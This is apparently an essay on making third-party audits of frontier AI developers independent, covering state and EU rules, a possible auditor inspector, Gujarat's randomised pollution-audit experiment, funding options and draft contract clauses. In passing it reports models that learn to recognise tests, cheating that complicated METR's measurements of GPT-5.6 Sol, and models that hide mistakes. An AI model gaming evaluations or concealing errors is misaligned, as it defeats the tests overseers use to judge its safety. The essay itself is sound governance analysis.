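| California SB 813 | No | Assessed company may pay | No control by the company; no pay tied to results | No assessment | State agency, for designated organisations |
| California AB 1405 | No | Not specified; a reasonable fee is allowed | No impairing ties, auditing of own work or job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former staff | No audit report | State agency, after a complaint |
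| New York RAISE Act | No | Not specified | Not specified | How far outside evaluators took part | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, with exceptions | Developer chooses | General independence from the developer | Possibly a summary of the developer's report | No dedicated body |
| White House accord | No; companies promised to use one | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody |

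Several independence safeguards have reached the grade of legal rule somewhere, but most of them haven't started to apply.

| Safeguard | Legal rule for AI audits? | Where, and from when |
|---|---|---|
| No payment tied to results | Yes | Illinois, 2028 |
| No financial interest in the developer | Yes | Illinois, 2028; California, 2029 |
| No auditing of one's own work | Yes | California, 2029 |
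| Limits on job moves | Partly | California, 2029; no wait after the audit |
| Access to necessary evidence | Yes | Illinois, 2028 |
| Disclosure of missing evidence | Partly | California, 2029; only to the audited company |
| Publication of the auditor's report | Partly | Illinois, 2028; the developer redacts it |
| Examiner chosen by someone other than the developer | Partly | EU, since August 2026, when the Commission uses its power |
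| Disclosure of fees, or a limit on fee dependence | No | – |
| Rotation | No | – |
| Public notice when a developer drops an evaluator | No | – |
| Routine inspection of auditors | No | – |

The gaps matter most when someone combines the laws. California's rules on job moves and self-review don't apply to an audit that checks only compliance with Illinois law, and Illinois's publication rule doesn't cover a California audit. A developer could have a compulsory audit in one state and a registered auditor in the other without the public getting both sets of safeguards.

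### Should someone inspect the AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, much as the SEC approves the PCAOB's. The body could hold auditors accountable by revoking their accreditation. It would need to adapt as quickly as the private sector. In the meantime, they want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund independent reviews of audit quality and publish the results.

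A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire as auditors. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has told officials to study a comparable system. Neither Congress nor Virginia had created a supervisor by the start of December.

The main reason to have an inspector is that almost nobody else can spot a careless audit. The public can't see the evidence, the developer may prefer a lenient auditor, and a rival auditor has no right to examine the files. The auditor knows how much checking it skipped, but competition for the next contract gives it a reason to keep quiet. Knowing that an inspector might read the files later gives the auditor a reason to be careful, even if the inspection never happens.

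There is some evidence from financial auditing that auditors are stricter when someone may check their work. Several countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even those that audited companies listed in the US. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign firms that the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. However, the countries that refused access may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

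Opponents worry about capture, where a supervisor starts to serve the industry it oversees. From 2015, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from a former PCAOB employee it had hired and others who still worked there. KPMG staff then reviewed some of the files again before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over its use of the lists and cheating on training tests. An AI supervisor would recruit from a much smaller pool, and many of the best candidates would have worked for a developer, an evaluator or both. SB 813 already requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies.

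Politicians could also capture the supervisor, because the government approval that gives it authority also gives each new administration a way to weaken it. A government that wanted fast AI development could appoint a board that rarely inspected anyone, and a government hostile to a particular company could push for a harsh report on it. The PCAOB's recent troubles show that this risk is more than theoretical.

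The cost is easier to deal with. Suppose a small supervisor employs 30 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and spends another $3 million a year on secure offices and computing. It would cost $15 million a year, or $2.5 million for each of six developers. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales, and a far smaller share for the largest ones. Evaluators would find it harder to spare the staff time. A non-profit with two experts on biological weapons might need one of them to spend weeks preparing for an inspection, so the rules would have to be lighter for small organisations, as some PCAOB rules are.

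The most serious objection is that a supervisor could lock evaluators into immature methods. When the PCAOB started work in 2003, it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards and revised them over time, but AI auditors have no comparable standards. If a supervisor approved a test too early, evaluators might keep running it to keep their accreditation, even after models had learned to recognise it or become too capable for it. METR's time estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating, which shows how unreliable an accepted measure can become.

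The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument against AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that a register was "premature" without objective standards and would produce audits of questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, testified that businesses wouldn't work without audited accounts and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

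The Chamber has a point about false confidence. AB 1405 requires the register to include a statement that the state doesn't endorse any auditor, but it also makes auditors print their registration number on every advertisement for covered audits. Many customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality.

But much of an inspector's work wouldn't depend on the science of testing. An inspector can find out whether the lead auditor owned shares in the developer, whether the fee depended on the result, whether the files support the report's claims, and whether the auditor disclosed the evidence it didn't get. Immature methods are therefore a weak reason to have no inspections, though they are a good reason to keep a supervisor from prescribing tests.

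America's first compulsory frontier AI audits are due in 2028 under the Illinois act. California's register doesn't cover them and need not open until 2029. Unless Congress or Illinois acts first, no one will inspect the auditors who carry them out.

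## Ways to close the gaps

Developers and evaluators could close several of these gaps before the first compulsory audits begin in 2028. An evaluator can disclose more about its own work without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer's agreement to remove an approval right or secure access to the next model. Only an industry body or a law can take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, because a developer that dislikes one evaluator's contract terms can sign with another.

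### What an evaluator can do alone

An evaluator can calculate the value of its free tokens by multiplying the number it used by the developer's public price, and then publish the result. For an unreleased model, it can use the price of the most similar model on sale. METR has disclosed one such figure, for the OpenAI credits it used in the Hugging Face investigation. A yearly total for each developer would be more useful, because it would also cover tokens used for general research.

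An evaluator can also list the requests that the developer refused. An entry such as "records of internal model use, requested on 3 March, refused" reveals no trade secrets and shows readers which conclusions to doubt. If an existing contract forbids such a list, the evaluator may still be able to publish a count, such as 14 requests, of which the developer met 11 in full and two in part.

Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all agreed to refuse certain terms. Brundage and colleagues name eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum: METR, AVERI, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and a Princeton University group. Even if all eight refused approval rights, a developer could turn to Apollo, Irregular or another organisation outside the group. The members don't yet act together on this, since SecureBio accepted an approval right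 from Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### What needs two signatures

The changes to the usual contract that would help most are removing the developer's right to approve the report, guaranteeing the evaluator access for a minimum term, and requiring a public notice if either side withdraws. Anthropic has already given up its veto over METR's reports. A developer would lose some control but get a more useful report, because a sceptical reader has little reason to believe a favourable report that the developer could have blocked.

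The minimum term should cover the developer's next two major models. An evaluator that is guaranteed access to the next model can criticise the current one without risking that access. The pressure to hold back criticism returns as the term runs out, so the two sides should settle any renewal before the evaluator starts its last report. If the term isn't renewed, a public notice, like the one a listed company files when it changes auditors, would let readers ask why.

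Even if a contract included all three terms, the developer would still have chosen the evaluator. Economists have tested what happens when someone else chooses, though in a very different industry.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

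The scheme required auditors to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards didn't prevent a market in cheap reports. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because accurate work didn't pay (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*).

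The same economists tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, and gave the full results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit. They randomly put 233 plants into a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

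- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

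The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings in the old system, without telling the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, those auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73 per cent of their readings as just below the limit (between 75 and 100 per cent of it), but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range.

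Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings in the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system reduced this to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. The new system therefore changed how the same auditors behaved, rather than only attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrank to between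 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. It seldom threatened to close plants that were slightly over a limit, but it warned of closure or cut off the electricity more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

A second experiment, which overlapped with the first, raised government inspections at some plants from about two a year to about four. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in preliminary results, so more visits alone seem to have achieved little.

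### What carries over to AI models

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so they couldn't measure how much each contributed. They expected some parts to fail on their own. With higher pay but no repeat checks, for example, an auditor could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change.

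Gujarat adopted only part of the package. Random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015, after the High Court approved them, but the regulator had not introduced on-site repeat checks by 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The 80 per cent figure therefore doesn't describe the scheme Gujarat went on to run, and an AI developer that accepted random assignment of evaluators without repeat checks couldn't rely on it either.

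Random assignment could in principle work for AI evaluators too, but it gets weaker when there are few of them. Suppose three are qualified and one is known to be lenient. A developer with a free choice can pick the lenient one every time. Under a lottery, that evaluator gets the job one time in three however it behaves, so being lenient doesn't get it more work. If the developer may reject one name, the lenient evaluator's chance rises to one in two, and if it may reject two, it can again choose the lenient one every time. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, so one rejection would have made almost no difference. An AI developer should be able to reject an evaluator only for a security reason that someone other than the developer has accepted.

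The assignments would also need to last longer than a year, because AI evaluators need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors must spend a lot of effort learning a client's business, as financial auditors do.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. The colleges could go back to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. A second AI evaluator could similarly repeat a simple measurement, such as how often a model hides mistakes, if given the same model version, settings and computing power. AVERI's encrypted test of a Google model suggests a way to do this without exposing the questions or the model. MINT reports that the encryption added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review. But AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's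 code, and the model was small enough to run on one chip.

Nobody can repeat a judgement in the same way. If METR calls a risk "very low" and a second evaluator calls it "moderate", neither rating can serve as the correct answer for scoring the other. The accuracy bonus would therefore do harm by paying evaluators to agree with whoever checked them. A better version would pay a fixed fee and have the second team check what it can: whether the transcripts exist, whether rescoring a random sample gives the same result, and whether the report mentions the tests that went badly.

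Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant. Most AI evaluations go to the developer and the public, and neither has to act on them. Better incentives could make those reports more truthful without making the models safer, unless a large customer or a regulator such as the European Commission responds.

### Who would hold the money?

The researchers in Gujarat raised the money for the central pool themselves. A permanent scheme for AI needs a lasting source of money and someone to spend it.

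The most detailed proposal is an AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie described in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. Each developer might then contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for a top company, in the same range as the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set entry requirements for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

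Total spending on computing would be a fairer basis for the contribution than capital spending. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so the cost of building those data centres appears in other companies' accounts.

Miles Brundage of AVERI has also raised pooled funding, as well as a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", under which a developer would pay for its own audit but someone else would choose the auditor. Gujarat now has a working example, in which plants pay a fixed cost and software assigns the auditors so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the match, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Brundage's phrase leaves open who would choose. If the Frontier Model Forum did, developers would still control the choice as a group.

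Appendix G of the paper by Brundage and colleagues lists others who could pay: insurers, a pool run by a regulator, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, or the whole industry through a levy. The paper focuses particularly on insurers and regulators because they benefit from accurate assessments rather than satisfied clients. It recommends no single option and calls for more research. Two of its authors work for an insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, so they have some stake in the insurer option.

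The table tests each option for three weaknesses. Free riding means benefiting from audits that others pay for.

| Option | Who controls the money? | Free riding | Dependence on government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooled fund | An independent non-profit, but developers can stop contributing | High, since a developer can stay out and still gain from public trust in the industry | Low |
| Developer pays but doesn't select | Whoever selects the auditor | Low among those taking part, but any developer can refuse | Low if an industry body selects, high if an agency does |
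| Insurers | The insurer | Some, if insurers rely on audits that rivals paid for | Moderate, because liability law creates the demand for cover |
| Business customers | The customers that pay | High, since each would prefer another to pay | Low |
| Pool run by a regulator | The regulator | Low, if the levy is compulsory | High |
| Industry levy | An industry body or independent organisation | High if voluntary, low if a law requires it | Moderate, if a law sets the levy |

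Insurers would have a strong reason to want accurate findings, but only about losses they might have to pay for. Some have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to pay someone to study it. Losses from a catastrophe could also far exceed any policy's coverage, so insurers would have less at stake than the public.

A compulsory levy, paid to an independent fund that assigns evaluators by lottery, looks like the best of these arrangements. It deals with free riding and takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The fund would still depend on government, though, as the PCAOB does, whose budget was cut despite its compulsory levy. The law could reduce that risk by fixing the levy's rate for several years and letting the fund keep a reserve.

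METR would also have to decide whether it could take money from the pool. It accepts no payment from AI companies, and the pool's money would still come from them through an intermediary. If a developer can't choose METR, withhold its payment or end its assignment, the main reason for refusing is gone. But some evaluators should keep relying on donors, so that someone outside the pool can criticise the evaluators it funds.

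### Would developers walk away?

The main objection to stricter terms is that nearly all external evaluation is voluntary. A developer that dislikes a contract can decline it, and the public then learns less than it would have under weaker terms. The developers with the most to hide would probably leave first. METR let companies withdraw from its Frontier Risk Report without this being made public for this reason, and the report was valuable.

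India offers some support for the objection. 3ie reports that pollution regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's reform but went on letting plants certify themselves. Neither state had a court order like the one in Gujarat, where industry had gone to court to end the audits. But in Gujarat, where audits were already compulsory, making them stricter didn't deter plants from filing reports. In the first year of the experiment, 70 per cent of plants in the new system filed a report, against 74 per cent in the old one. In the second year the figures were 70 and 64 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

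The evidence from AI companies in 2026 is mixed, but it doesn't show developers withdrawing over stricter terms. Four took part in the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve it, though others may have declined or withdrawn without this becoming public. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR in October, and by the start of December there was no sign that it had reduced METR's access after the critical report in November.

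OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer is more likely to narrow an evaluator's work than to refuse it. According to MINT, Apollo called in July 2026 for outside assessments of training runs and suggested starting with an outdated run to protect secrets. Later that month, OpenAI excluded training from the Hugging Face investigation. By November, it had agreed to let METR study misbehaviour in a training run, a subject it had earlier refused to discuss, but on narrower terms than METR wanted.

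Public pressure after the Hugging Face attack probably explains much of this, and that pressure may fade. The developers had also publicly promised to admit evaluators, which made refusing embarrassing. Evaluators should use this leverage to secure contracts now, because a contract can stay in force after the pressure fades.

How much a stricter term would harm the developer also matters. Publishing a fee, a list of refused requests or a notice of withdrawal reveals nothing about how a model works, so a developer that rejects an agreement over one of these is probably not trying to protect its technology. Evaluators should expect to compromise when they ask for training data or the right to publish technical evidence, because these could reveal how the model works.

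An evaluator can still accept weak terms for an experiment or a measurement, as long as it publishes the terms. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was useful even though OpenAI could have blocked it. An evaluator should insist on stronger terms when it tells the public whether to believe a developer's confidential evidence, because a favourable verdict that the developer had to approve can reassure people who would otherwise have been more careful.

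### Clauses for one engagement

The clauses below are for a review of a developer's risk report by an evaluator the developer has chosen. Since evaluators are unlikely to sue, most clauses work without a court. For example, if the developer misses a deadline, the evaluator may go ahead. A lawyer would need to add definitions and adapt the wording to local law.

| Clause | Gap it closes |
|---|---|
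| **Scope.** The evaluator will publish its questions and criteria before it sees the evidence. Its report will list every later change and who asked for it. | The developer can steer the work towards convenient questions. |
| **Evidence.** The developer will answer each request in writing within five working days. The evaluator may publish a general description of any request that the developer refused or answered late. | No rule makes the evaluator's conclusion reflect missing evidence. |
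| **Accuracy.** A named executive will sign a statement that the developer's answers are complete and true. The evaluator may publish it. | The law against misleading auditors doesn't protect evaluators. |
| **Payment.** The developer will pay any fee in full before the work starts. Both sides will publish the fee, its share of the evaluator's income, and the list price of all free tokens and credits. | Readers can't calculate fee dependence, and a developer can withhold money after a bad finding. |
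| **Conflicts.** Nobody who can change the conclusions may own shares in the developer or a direct rival, review their own earlier work, or discuss a job with the developer during the engagement. | Few evaluators publish rules on shareholdings, other work and job moves. |
| **Team.** The developer may reject a team member only on security grounds, which it must give in writing. No one may lead this work for more than three years. | A developer can keep out a critic, and a long-serving lead can grow too trusting. |
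| **Publication.** The developer has ten working days to mark information that appears on an agreed list of protected subjects. The evaluator may then publish without approval. | Approval rights let a developer block or delay a report. |
| **Redactions.** The report will show where each redaction is and give the reason. The evaluator may say that it disagrees, and whether a conclusion depends on the missing text. The developer's board will receive the full version. | A developer can change what a report seems to show by removing evidence. |
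| **Term.** The evaluator will have the same access to the developer's next two major models. The developer may end this early only for a serious breach that an agreed arbitrator has confirmed, but may suspend access for ten working days in an emergency. | An evaluator may soften a report to keep its access. |
| **Notice.** If either side ends, suspends or doesn't renew the agreement, the developer will announce it within four business days and describe any unresolved disagreement. The evaluator may publish a reply. | A developer can leave without the public knowing. |
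| **Second reader.** A person from another organisation may read the full draft and the main evidence under the same security rules, and may publish a note of disagreement. | Nobody inspects the evaluator's work. |
| **Authorities.** Nothing in the agreement stops the evaluator or its staff from reporting a suspected crime or serious danger to a public authority. | Confidentiality terms may leave evaluators unsure what they can report. |
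| **Openness.** Both sides will publish the agreement and any later change to it, apart from security details. | Secret contracts can change without anyone outside noticing. |

Few developers will agree to all of this at first. The evaluator can give up the second reader or accept a shorter term and still produce a useful report, if it tells readers what it conceded. It should insist on the rights to publish its conclusions and to list refused requests, and on the notice of withdrawal, because without them readers may never learn what else it gave up.
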